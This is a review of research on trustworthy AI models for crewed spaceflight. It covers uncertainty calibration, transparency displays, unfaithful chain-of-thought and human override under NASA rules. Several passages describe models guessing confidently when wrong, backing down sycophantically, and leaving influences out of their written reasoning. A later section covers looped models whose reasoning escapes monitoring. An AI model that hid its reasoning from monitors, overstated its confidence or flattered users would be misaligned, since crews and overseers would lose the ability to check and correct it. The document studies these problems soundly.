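The 2026 paper, published in *Nature*, develops the same argument with newer models. The researchers used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to always guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, almost the same as o4-mini. The two models seem to have known about the same amount and differed mainly in how often they guessed.

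In February 2026 the researchers ran the same questions on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. This time some of the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but when it was three or nine times the reward for a right answer, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

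The researchers also tried a simple check in which the model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree. The table shows the results when the instructions did not mention a penalty. The figures for wrong answers are derived from the published scores by subtraction, and the model declined in the remaining cases.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
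|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. It takes extra computing and cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. A crew's assistant would presumably do better than this on questions about its own spacecraft if it had the manuals.

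Tests on medical questions have mostly asked models to state their confidence, and the results are poor. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), 12 models gave an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked well calibrated overall because its average confidence of about 70% was close to its accuracy of 74%, but its confidence was similar for right answers (70.5%) and wrong ones (67.4%), much like the uniform assistant in the earlier example. Newer models do not necessarily do better. ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate model in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026), but its stated confidence was not significantly related to whether it was right.

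AI models can sound certain even when they make serious errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested how models explain scan results to patients and found that the models presented 88.4% of the worst-rated errors with high confidence. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

A model's internal probabilities are often a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. When a model writes an answer, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and software can read these numbers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared them with stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of American medical exams. The internal probabilities gave a better (lower) Brier score for every model. The gain was small for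 GPT-4o, from 0.10 to 0.09. For Phi-3-Mini, a much smaller model, stated confidence scored 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by claiming to be 50% sure every time. Such unreliable stated confidence could be a problem in spaceflight, where an assistant has to run on computers that the crew carries and may have to be a small model.

Internal probabilities can help show how reliable a model's answers are outside medicine too. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models chose between two abstracts, and they were correct more often when the probabilities they calculated for the two were further apart. An assistant may therefore already compute much of what an astronaut needs to know about its uncertainty without including it in its answers.

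### Admitting a mistake

An admission of error helps a crew only if the system is more likely to make it when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Suppose a crew questions all 100 of an assistant's fault diagnoses, of which 70 were right. If the assistant apologises and withdraws every one, it has admitted all 30 errors, but the crew still cannot tell which diagnoses were wrong. If it instead withdraws 24 of the 30 wrong diagnoses and 14 of the 70 right ones, about 63% of the diagnoses it withdraws are wrong, compared with only about 10% of those it stands by and 30% of the original 100.

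Testers therefore have to measure how often a system withdraws right answers as well as wrong ones. They should also vary how they question an answer, because sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, could make a system back down whenever someone sounds doubtful. Asking the system to "check that again" is a fairer test than telling it "that's wrong".

The two-answer check offers indirect evidence that models can detect some of their own errors when nobody has challenged the answer. But the check happens before the user sees an answer. Withdrawing an answer that the crew has already acted on is harder, because other decisions may depend on it. If an assistant admits that it miscounted the spare filters, somebody has to redo the oxygen plan that relied on the count. A useful admission would list what the wrong answer affected.

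### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell how sure a model is from what it writes. They showed 301 American adults questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were hard enough that most people could not judge the answers from their own knowledge, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

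In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three different lengths that opened with wording of low, medium or high confidence. The wording affected their estimates, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

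Expressing uncertainty can therefore lower trust in the answers that deserve less of it. An astronaut who is less confident in an uncertain diagnosis has better-calibrated trust, even if she would rate the assistant lower in a survey. The effect of answer length is more worrying, because a crew that asks for longer answers may become more confident without good reason.

Designers also need to know how people interpret particular phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people each saw 106 trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary assistant called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer without seeing it. For another 25 people, the researchers used these choices to match Marvin's wording to his accuracy, so that he sounded sure when right and doubtful when wrong. A space agency could test a crew's responses to such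 phrases in the same way, then have the assistant use each phrase as the crew understands it. Two crew members might still read the same phrase differently, so they would need to agree beforehand on what it means.

Percentages seem to avoid the problem, but they can be awkward, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers using a decision aid that showed its estimates in different ways. The researchers expected more detailed estimates to increase trust and reliance, and ranges to decrease both, but the effects were not that uniform. In their analysis of reliance, the drivers' trust scores had no significant effect. A crew could therefore say that it trusts an honest assistant less and still use it just as much. Steyvers and colleagues tested words and *Missing Pieces* tested numbers, so the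 two studies do not show which form works better.

People may not make better decisions even when an AI gives them better estimates. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) asked people to judge claims with different kinds of AI help. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgements were wrong. People were less confident with an AI explanation than with retrieved evidence, whether their judgements were right or wrong. A warning that makes a crew doubt everything equally would not help them decide what to check.

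References can mislead people too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust in answers that the sources do little to support. People may also overrate the machine from the start. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025) describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which people credited an AI system with more confidence than a human who had given the same response. An assistant may therefore need to express doubt more plainly than a human colleague would.

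### When candour loses to confidence

People often reward AI systems for answering when they don't know, even though they ask for systems that admit ignorance. A buyer who compares o4-mini and GPT-5-mini by the share of questions they answer correctly would choose o4-mini, which got 4.6 percentage points more right. But it also got 56 points more wrong, giving more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers about most faults aboard a spacecraft would do at least that much harm.

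The raters who prefer confident answers may value honesty too, but they see each answer only briefly and don't bear the consequences as an astronaut would. However, an astronaut whose assistant declined to answer 63 of every 100 questions might soon stop asking it anything.

Anderson's respondents wanted AI to be at least 99% error-free, but a system could meet that standard and still be useless if it answered only the easiest questions. A requirement for a crew's assistant should therefore set a minimum share of questions it must answer, as well as the share of its answers that must be right. The accuracy requirement is still needed because the system could otherwise guess to answer enough questions.

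The *Nature* paper's main proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that is 75%. When wrong answers lost 1 point, telling GPT-5 the penalty, with no other change, raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18. The two-answer check raised it further, to 0.30. Under this scoring, a developer who makes a model more honest also improves its test results.

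The rule needs adjusting for emergencies, when saying nothing can also do harm. If giving no answer loses A points, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above (L − A) / (1 + L). For example, if a wrong answer about the location of a hull puncture loses 3 points (L = 3) and no answer loses 2 (A = 2), the threshold falls from 75% to 25%. When its chance of being right is between those two figures, the assistant should give its best guess and state clearly that it is a guess. At the same confidence during a routine inspection, where a wrong answer still loses 3 points but no answer loses none, it should say that it doesn't know.

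### Calling in a human

Anderson recommends that an AI system automatically involve a person when confidence in its answer is low, whether that confidence comes from the system itself or from separate checks. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, similarly propose that the AI system flag anomalies and people judge the flagged cases, with explicit thresholds for when the system should defer and when people should override it. The main weakness of any such arrangement, which they also identify, is that AI can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and would then not call anyone.

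A model's confidence ratings can fail to flag most of its errors. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), GPT-4o answered 237 questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It got 71 wrong and gave 67 of those answers a rating of 8 or higher. If a nurse had checked only the answers rated below 8, she would have reviewed five, four of them wrong. Those checks would have been useful, but the other 67 errors would have gone through without a warning.

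Engineers could choose better triggers for calling a person than the system's stated confidence, such as low internal probabilities, disagreement between two of its answers, or sensor readings outside the range covered in testing. With more triggers, the system would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, and a crew of four already dealing with 30 alarms might start to ignore them. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that tired people also miss routine errors.

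Someone who knows more than the system also has to be available. In a hospital that may be a specialist down the corridor, but on Mars it may be a crewmate with a few weeks of medical training. Sending a message to a specialist on Earth and getting a reply can take up to 44 minutes. An assistant that is unsure about a rash could send the question to Earth and tell the crew. If it is unsure why the cabin is losing pressure, it has to give the crew its best guess, how likely that guess is to be wrong, and the quickest way to check.

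## Explaining decisions and showing what the system is doing

A crew can check an assistant's best guess faster if they can see what the assistant is doing and how it reached the guess. Most of Anderson's respondents wanted AI decisions to be fully explainable, but people use "transparency" to mean at least three things. An astronaut may want to know what the system is doing now, why it chose to do that, or what it will do next. A display that lists every valve the software has opened doesn't tell her why it opened them, and a good explanation of the last decision may not help her predict the next one.

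Crews who ask for a transparent machine want one whose workings they can see. Some engineers use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. They call a remote-controlled robot transparent if its operator can work as though there were no machine in between, as *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains.

### The levels of the transparency model

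Researchers often design their displays around a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). Situation awareness means noticing the facts around you, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen soon. Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, set out three levels of information a system would have to show for its operator to understand the system itself in this way.

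- Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

The table shows what an assistant might display at each level if a stuck valve had caused the carbon dioxide scrubber failure in Anderson's survey. The details are invented.

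| Level | What the assistant shows | What the crew can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The backup is running and carbon dioxide is steady. The assistant has finished testing the main scrubber and proposes replacing valve 3. | Confirm that the backup is on and find the spare valve |
| 2 | Air pressure is high before valve 3 and low after it, and the fan is running at normal speed. This suggests a stuck valve, not a failed fan. The repair must not cut power to the backup. | Read the gauges and look for another cause |
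| 3 | The repair should take 40 minutes and has an 80% chance of working. If it fails, the backup can carry on for nine days. | Decide whether to start now or sleep first |

Chen and colleagues put the system's intended actions in level 1 and the consequences of those actions in level 3. An astronaut with her hand inside the scrubber urgently needs to know that the assistant is about to restart the fan, which is level 1 information. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an earlier review that found researchers have not always divided the levels in the same way, so two experiments on "level 3" may have tested different displays.

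A system does not always need to show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. After a hull puncture, an assistant might propose closing the laboratory hatch and predict that this will keep the air in the rest of the craft. But if a faulty sensor has led it to choose the wrong compartment, the crew is unlikely to notice without seeing its reasons. The assistant could add the most important fact, such as "pressure is falling fastest in the laboratory". The scrubber failure is less urgent, so the crew has time for all three levels.

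*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on people who share control with robots, links many failures of situation awareness to missing Level 1 information. Anderson recommends that an onboard AI continuously report the spacecraft's trajectory, fuel, oxygen and anything abnormal, using terms and symbols the crew already knows.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always increase trust. An operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. So when people in an experiment trust a transparent system more, this shows that the transparency worked only if the system deserved the extra trust.

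### Brief reasons now and full logs later

In their written comments, Anderson's respondents disagreed about explanations. One thought an AI assistant would be useful in emergencies, assuming it could "fully explain its suggestions" and how it had worked through the problem. Another wrote that emergencies often call for speed, and that it is important to understand how the crew got there once the systems are safe. A third wrote that full explanations are not always possible, even in theory, for the best-performing systems, and would be more comfortable with a system shown to outperform humans, even if it could not explain every decision.

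The most detailed proposal came from a respondent who wanted to choose how much the system explains, from "Highly Detailed" to "Generic". The system could give its reasons as it made a decision, or work them out later from its logs when it had spare computing power. In a critical moment, it would record just enough to support a fuller explanation later. Anderson recommends research on such graded explanations, including which logs would best help with training, investigations and accountability.

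*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar design in a program that plans routes to keep aircraft apart. Afterwards, a controller can replay each conflict step by step and see how the program classified it, which strategy it picked from a ranked list, and how it changed the aircraft's routes. The designers intend the replay for testing and training, because so much detail would burden controllers in routine work for no benefit.

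Ordinary software can log the sensor readings, the documents the assistant looked up, the commands it sent and the time of each. If a language model later writes an explanation of why it acted, that explanation is new output and can be wrong. The crew should keep the original log and use the model's explanation as a guide to it.

If the model is frozen, engineers on Earth could also test a decision by giving their copy the recorded inputs, changing one of them, such as a pressure reading, and seeing whether the decision changes. They would have to repeat the test several times, because even a frozen model can give different answers to the same inputs, but they would learn which inputs mattered without relying on the model's own explanation.

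Leaving the explanation until later can let a mistake go unnoticed, though. If the assistant misreads a sensor during one alarm and another sounds 20 minutes later, the crew may rely on the assistant again before anybody has opened the log. That is a reason to include the most important reading in even the shortest emergency message.

### How missing explanations affect a team

Most experiments on transparency pair one person with one system, but a spacecraft has several people aboard. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) studied 19 teams, each made up of two students and a program presented as an AI teammate. The teams used past crime records to place markers on a map of Denver where they expected crimes to happen. They played eight six-minute rounds and earned a cash bonus for the crimes they "caught".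 The program placed 12 markers in each round, and the students could move any they disagreed with.

In the high-transparency condition, the program gave a reason for each placement and rated its certainty as high or medium. In the low-transparency condition, it gave no reason and listed its certainty as unknown. The table shows the estimated effect (B) of withholding this information, adjusted for the round and for differences between people and teams. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

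| Measure | Effect of low transparency (B) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program | −0.30 | −0.46 to −0.14 |
| Trust in the human teammate | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.03 |
| Quality of teamwork, as the students rated it | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |
| Program's markers left in place, out of 12 | −0.34 | −0.73 to 0.05 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 20 | 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.69 |

Withholding explanations lowered trust in the program about as much as making it less reliable did (−0.31). Trust between the two humans also fell, which is more surprising because neither had changed. Eloy and colleagues think the missing communication disrupted the whole team's cohesion. Perhaps the students also had less to discuss when the program gave no reasons. Astronauts who have trained together for years may be less affected than two students in separate rooms on a video call.

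The students said they trusted the program less without explanations, but they did not override it significantly more often. Their ratings of mental demand did not change significantly either, though sensors on their heads picked up more activity in a brain area linked to mental effort when the explanations were missing. Since the version without explanations left out both the program's reasons and its certainty, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

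Eloy and colleagues also found no sign that the explanations calibrated trust. Explanations that did so should have raised trust more in the reliable version of the program than in the unreliable one, or even lowered it in the unreliable one. There was no significant difference of this kind, but a study of 38 people could easily have missed a modest one.

### Better decisions or just more agreement

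An explanation can help someone tell good advice from bad, or it can make all advice more persuasive. Suppose an assistant recommends 100 repairs and is right about 80 of them. The table compares a crew that sees no explanations with crews that see persuasive or informative ones. A decision is correct if the crew accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| Explanations | Right advice accepted, of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | Correct decisions |
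|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative | 72 | 8 | 84 |

Persuasive explanations lead to nine more correct decisions, but only because the crew agrees more often with an assistant that is usually right. The crew also carries out three more wrong repairs. If one of them destroys the main scrubber, the extra correct decisions may not outweigh the loss. Researchers therefore need to report how often people accept wrong advice as well as how often they decide correctly.

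In some experiments, transparency has helped people reject a system's mistakes. Eloy and colleagues describe one by Hussein and colleagues, in which people worked with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the system's reliability made people rely on it more and reject its recommendations less often. When trust came from transparency, they rejected more of its wrong recommendations, which improved their performance.

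Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. In one, people with more information about an agent's plans accepted more of the right ones and rejected more of the wrong ones, and a similar experiment had much the same result. Greater transparency sped up responses in some experiments and slowed them in another. It increased mental workload in two experiments, and reduced it or left it unchanged in the others that reported on workload.

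Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) explains the usual method, in which researchers blank the screen at a random moment and ask factual questions about what was happening. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness. One team did both and found that transparency improved people's answers but not their self-ratings. Crew members' opinions of how well an assistant keeps them informed may therefore be a poor guide to how much they know.

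Three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators may be the most relevant to spaceflight because, like astronauts, these operators monitor complicated machinery that rarely fails. Displays that showed what automation was doing to individual components led to faster responses and a lower workload. Operators reported better awareness when the system gave both the failure and its cause, but not when it gave only the failure. In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. The operators were no more aware of the situation, noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less plant information, perhaps because they watched the agent instead of the plant. This suggests that spacecraft designers should show the assistant's activity on the life support display rather than on a separate screen.

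Chen's own group is more positive. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that performance improved consistently across their studies as systems became more transparent. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, also reports that transparency improved performance and trust in simulations, but that it increased workload and slowed decisions in some conditions. Van de Merwe and colleagues see a promising overall trend with many exceptions. Twelve of their 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and the smallest had ten participants.

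The form of an explanation may matter as well as the amount. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones. For example, "pressure is high before valve 3" is descriptive and gives the crew something to check, while "replace valve 3" is prescriptive.

### Advice in the controller's own style

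People may accept advice because it resembles what they would have done anyway. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 16 air traffic controllers received advice that was sometimes a disguised recording of their own earlier solutions. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster than they did with advice in a different style.

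Westin and colleagues then tested both style and transparency with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts between pairs of aircraft. Weeks later, they received advice that followed their own habits, followed the habits of the whole group, or came from a program that tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. The researchers also varied how much explanation came with the advice. Controllers saw only a line for the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation.

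Matching the advice to the controllers' style affected how often they accepted it and how much they agreed with it. The distance between the aircraft was particularly important, and controllers responded better to the optimised advice when it aimed for a distance close to the one they preferred. Transparency made no difference overall, though its effect depended on how well the advice matched the controller's style. The researchers had too little data to train a separate AI model for each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's earlier solutions. The test also used only two traffic situations, which each controller faced nine times.

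*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, from the same project, sorts AI systems by style and transparency. "Peculiar" AI does something strange but explains it, while "confusing" AI does "the right thing" without explaining. These labels equate familiar solutions with right ones, but a controller with a bad habit would probably welcome advice that repeated it. An astronaut would find it easy to accept an assistant that copied her approach to repairs, but she would lose a second opinion.

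A crew presumably needs an explanation most when the advice surprises them. A line or two is enough when an assistant proposes the repair everybody expected, but if it proposes shutting down a pump that seems to be working, it should give its reasons before anyone asks.

Controllers can also understand a system well and still not trust it. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud as they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon works out the best plans for many aircraft together. The display marked which other aircraft limited what the program could safely do with a given aircraft, and it also showed Falcon's plans.

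These displays helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and dismissed the danger as "basically nothing". Hawk was easier to follow, while Falcon showed more of its intentions but gave the controllers a lot to interpret.

Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers decide whether to trust a program but does not guarantee trust. Controllers could see what a program was doing, accept that it was safe, and still distrust it because a good controller would have done better. They also thought less of a program when it repeated a mistake. The findings are preliminary and include no figures, but they fit the idea of calibrated trust better than a simple rise in trust ratings would.

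### Why written reasoning can mislead

Hawk's display can show the same risks that its rules act on, but a language model's explanation has no such fixed link to how the model reached its answer. Many recent models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps affect the answer because the model processes them as it produces each new word. But most of the calculation happens inside the model, and nothing requires the model to write down everything that influences it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

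A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. The model may internally favour an answer before it writes its first step, so the steps merely justify that answer. It may also leave out something that influenced it, or do part of the reasoning without writing it down.

Testers can look for gaps between an assistant's written reasoning and the real cause of its answer by changing one thing at a time. They might give an assistant the scrubber's sensor readings twice, adding the second time that the commander suspects the fan. If the diagnosis changes from the valve to the fan, the commander's remark probably caused the change, and written reasoning that mentions only airflow has left it out. Over several hundred such pairs, testers could count how often the remark changed the diagnosis and how often the reasoning mentioned its influence. They could also delete or alter some of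 the written steps. If the answer hardly ever changes, it probably didn't depend much on those steps.

An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates how the assistant reached its answer, can still be useful. If the assistant blames valve 3 and says that the pressure upstream of it is high, an astronaut can check the gauge, and the reading is good evidence whatever led the assistant to blame the valve. But if a remark by the commander actually led it to that answer, she cannot use the explanation to predict what the assistant will do next time. Explanations should therefore rest on facts that the crew can check.

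Users often do not see a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed companies' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI's reasoning models gave users summaries instead of the full text. Anthropic offered either the full text or a summary written by a model, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A summary can introduce further errors by leaving out a step. A spacecraft that carried its own open model could save all the text the model wrote, but that text might still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

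*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a July 2025 paper whose title describes the chance to monitor AI through its written reasoning as "new and fragile". It also cites a Fortune article of 3 September 2026 in which safety experts warned that the novel design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could make future AI agents harder to monitor. A week later, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed tracking how a model's design affects monitoring.

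*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) lists posts claiming that Astra can do a lot of multi-step reasoning without writing down any of the steps. A looped model passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word, so it can do more work that never appears as text. The paper also cites work indicating that models become harder to monitor when developers penalise long reasoning in training. This is a problem for a crew that wants short answers, but developers could instead let the assistant reason at length, keep the full text in the log and show the crew a few lines.

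Even if Astra can solve a problem without writing out the steps, it may still describe its reasons accurately when someone asks. But the crew would have less evidence for checking the description, and engineers would have to rely more on tests in which they change the inputs and observe the result.

### The case for performance over explanation

If explanations can be unfaithful or merely persuasive, Anderson's respondent has a good reason to prefer proof of performance. People often want explanations because they cannot tell directly whether a system is reliable. If an assistant has diagnosed thousands of realistic faults more accurately than people do, that record may be better evidence than a plausible explanation of one fault. The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon partly supported this view, because seeing how the programs worked did not make up for poor decisions.

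Whether the system passes the respondent's test depends on which people it has to outperform. An assistant might easily do better than four tired crew members and still do worse than mission control. The fair comparison is the crew alone for urgent faults, and the crew with advice from Earth for repairs that can wait a day.

The comparison also takes a lot of testing. If crews diagnosed 85% of simulated faults correctly and the assistant diagnosed 95%, testers would need about 140 faults for the crews and another 140 for the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need as many again for each kind of fault they wanted to judge separately.

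Even a large set of tests cannot cover everything. Another of Anderson's respondents doubted that anybody could fully anticipate what the first people travelling to Mars will encounter. When a fault is unlike any in the tests, the assistant's record is little help in judging its diagnosis, and the reasons it gives may be the only sign that it has misunderstood the problem. If it attributes the fault to a valve that the crew removed last month, they will know to ignore the diagnosis.

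Suppose an agency has to choose between an unexplained assistant that is right 95% of the time and an explained one that is right 90% of the time. Over 100 faults, the first makes five errors and the second makes ten. The explained assistant is the better choice only if the crew uses its explanations to correct more than five of its errors, and each right answer they wrongly reject cancels out one correction. The crew might manage this if they had a day to repair a scrubber, but they probably would not if they had a minute to find a hull puncture, and then the unexplained assistant would be better.

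## Human authority and the power to override

Nearly everyone who finished Anderson's survey wanted a human to be able to override the AI at all times. This wish combines three demands, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

### Scope, approval and override

- Scope: people decide in advance what the AI may do, and it does nothing else.
- Approval: the AI asks before an important action and waits for a yes.
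- Override: a person can stop what the AI is doing, or reverse or replace what it has done.

In the failed-scrubber scenario, a crew might authorise an assistant to test the main scrubber and change fan speeds, but never to cut power to the backup. The assistant might need approval before venting cabin air to clear a blockage. An override would let somebody halt a test. Without one, the assistant could run a damaging test to the end even if it kept to its scope. Without a fixed scope, it might cut the backup's power while everybody was asleep, with nobody awake to use the override.

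Human approval matters most for actions that a later override can't undo. If software dims the lights at the wrong moment, somebody can turn them up again. But vented oxygen is gone, and a second engine burn to cancel a mistaken one uses still more propellant.

Approval also takes time. If an assistant makes 100 decisions a day and a person needs a minute to consider each, approving them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. A busy crew would soon start approving decisions without reading them, which would cause delay without adding any human judgement. A sensible rule might require approval only for actions that are irreversible, could injure someone or use up scarce supplies.

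Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the human's role to the time available. A human "in the loop" approves decisions, which works when they are widely spaced, as in planning a trajectory. When decisions come too fast for people, a human "on the loop" supervises the system instead. A system with humans "out of the loop" acts alone after some initial guidance, for example where regular communication is impossible. On a Mars mission, the crew could be on the loop for a system while mission control, 22 minutes away by radio, is effectively out of the loop.

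### Why people want the final say

Accountability is one reason people want authority over an AI crew member. A respondent to Anderson's survey wrote, crediting IBM, that "a computer cannot be held accountable, therefore a computer cannot make a decision". Anderson prints a fuller version at the front of her dissertation and attributes it to a 1979 IBM training manual. That version rules out only a "management decision" by a computer. The respondent's version would not even let a cooling pump shut itself down when it got too cold, whereas the IBM version allows this as long as people choose the temperature limit and answer for it.

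An astronaut also needs real control over an action to be accountable for it. If she had only three seconds to approve it, she hardly made the decision, and blaming her afterwards would not make the next flight safer.

Unforeseen situations are another reason to let the crew override the AI. One respondent argued that because people create all automation, errors and shortsighted programming are bound to occur, so the crew must be able to take over at any time. Another thought an override was critical beyond Earth's neighbourhood because people still do not understand how AI makes decisions.

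Anderson gives the example of a spacecraft on course to hit debris. The software finds a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, but the crew would be unlikely to choose it because it adds several months to the journey. She suggests that the system present several options with their risks and benefits and let the crew decide. Even the option with the shortest delay might not be the best, because it could have consequences that the software did not anticipate.

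People can also misjudge a new situation, and a frightened crew may improvise badly. But people can notice when the software is pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense, such as saving propellant when someone urgently needs a hospital. Software that has no information about the emergency will keep trying to save propellant.

A third respondent argued that the people aboard should control every system, including the AI, because they are the ones at risk. This argument does not depend on the crew making better decisions. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right to recommend it. But a patient usually risks only her own life, whereas an astronaut who stops an emergency procedure may endanger the whole crew. The argument is therefore stronger for giving authority to the commander or the crew as a whole than for giving each person a veto.

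An override also protects against bad instructions from people. One respondent recalled HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and warned that hidden or conflicting instructions could corrupt anything an AI is connected to. A crew could use an override without first working out whether the fault lay in the model or in its instructions. Anderson adds that crews may also need manual control while they repair or update the AI.

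### What NASA requires

NASA certifies that a spacecraft is safe for people through a process called human-rating. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) contains the requirements for the technical side of this process. NASA moved them unchanged from an older directive, and they apply to software and automation in general.

| Subject | Requirement | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
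| General control | The crew can monitor, operate and control the spacecraft's systems | Applies where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an early return |
| Override | The crew can manually override high-level software and automation | Does not apply if the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophe |
| Steering | The crew can control the flight path and the direction the craft points | Does not apply early in the ascent if manual control would bring no benefit |
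| Failing launch rocket | The spacecraft starts an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophe | The crew and ground control can also start one |
| Approaching uncrewed craft | The crew can at least order it to stop, continue or move away | Applies where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an early return |

Most of the survey's respondents wanted an override to always be possible. NASA's requirement is weaker because it makes an exception for cases in which taking over would itself cause a catastrophe, which includes a crew member's death or permanent disability. Designers would have to identify these cases in advance, because a crew cannot work them out during an emergency.

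Crews can control a system without having a switch for every component. NASA gives the example of the valves that meter propellant to an engine, which a person probably could not operate one by one. A throttle that moves several valves together would give the crew control over the result. The same approach could work for an AI system that adjusts hundreds of settings a minute. The crew could tell it to hold the cabin at 21 degrees or return to the last safe state, without reversing each adjustment themselves.

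The steering requirement is stricter than Anderson's proposal for avoiding debris. NASA does not count choosing between options from the automatic guidance as manual control. The crew must be able to fly any path the flight control system can manage. A menu of three safe routes is useful, but it does not let the crew take a different route if the software has left out the best one or misjudged where the debris is.

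NASA prefers that manual steering run through an independent flight control system that bypasses whatever has failed. The crew's command to stop an AI assistant needs the same separation. If the command passes through the assistant's own software, a fault in that software could block it.

A person who takes over also has to be able to do the job. NASA requires displays, instruments or windows that show the crew what the craft is doing. It also ordinarily requires the craft to handle well enough to earn one of the top three ratings on a ten-point pilots' scale. Anderson describes research at NASA's Johnson Space Center on how spaceflight affects people's ability to take manual control during a simulated lunar landing. The researchers are studying changes in balance and thinking, since either could make an astronaut worse at flying when she needs to take over. Anderson also warns that crews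 who rely too much on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

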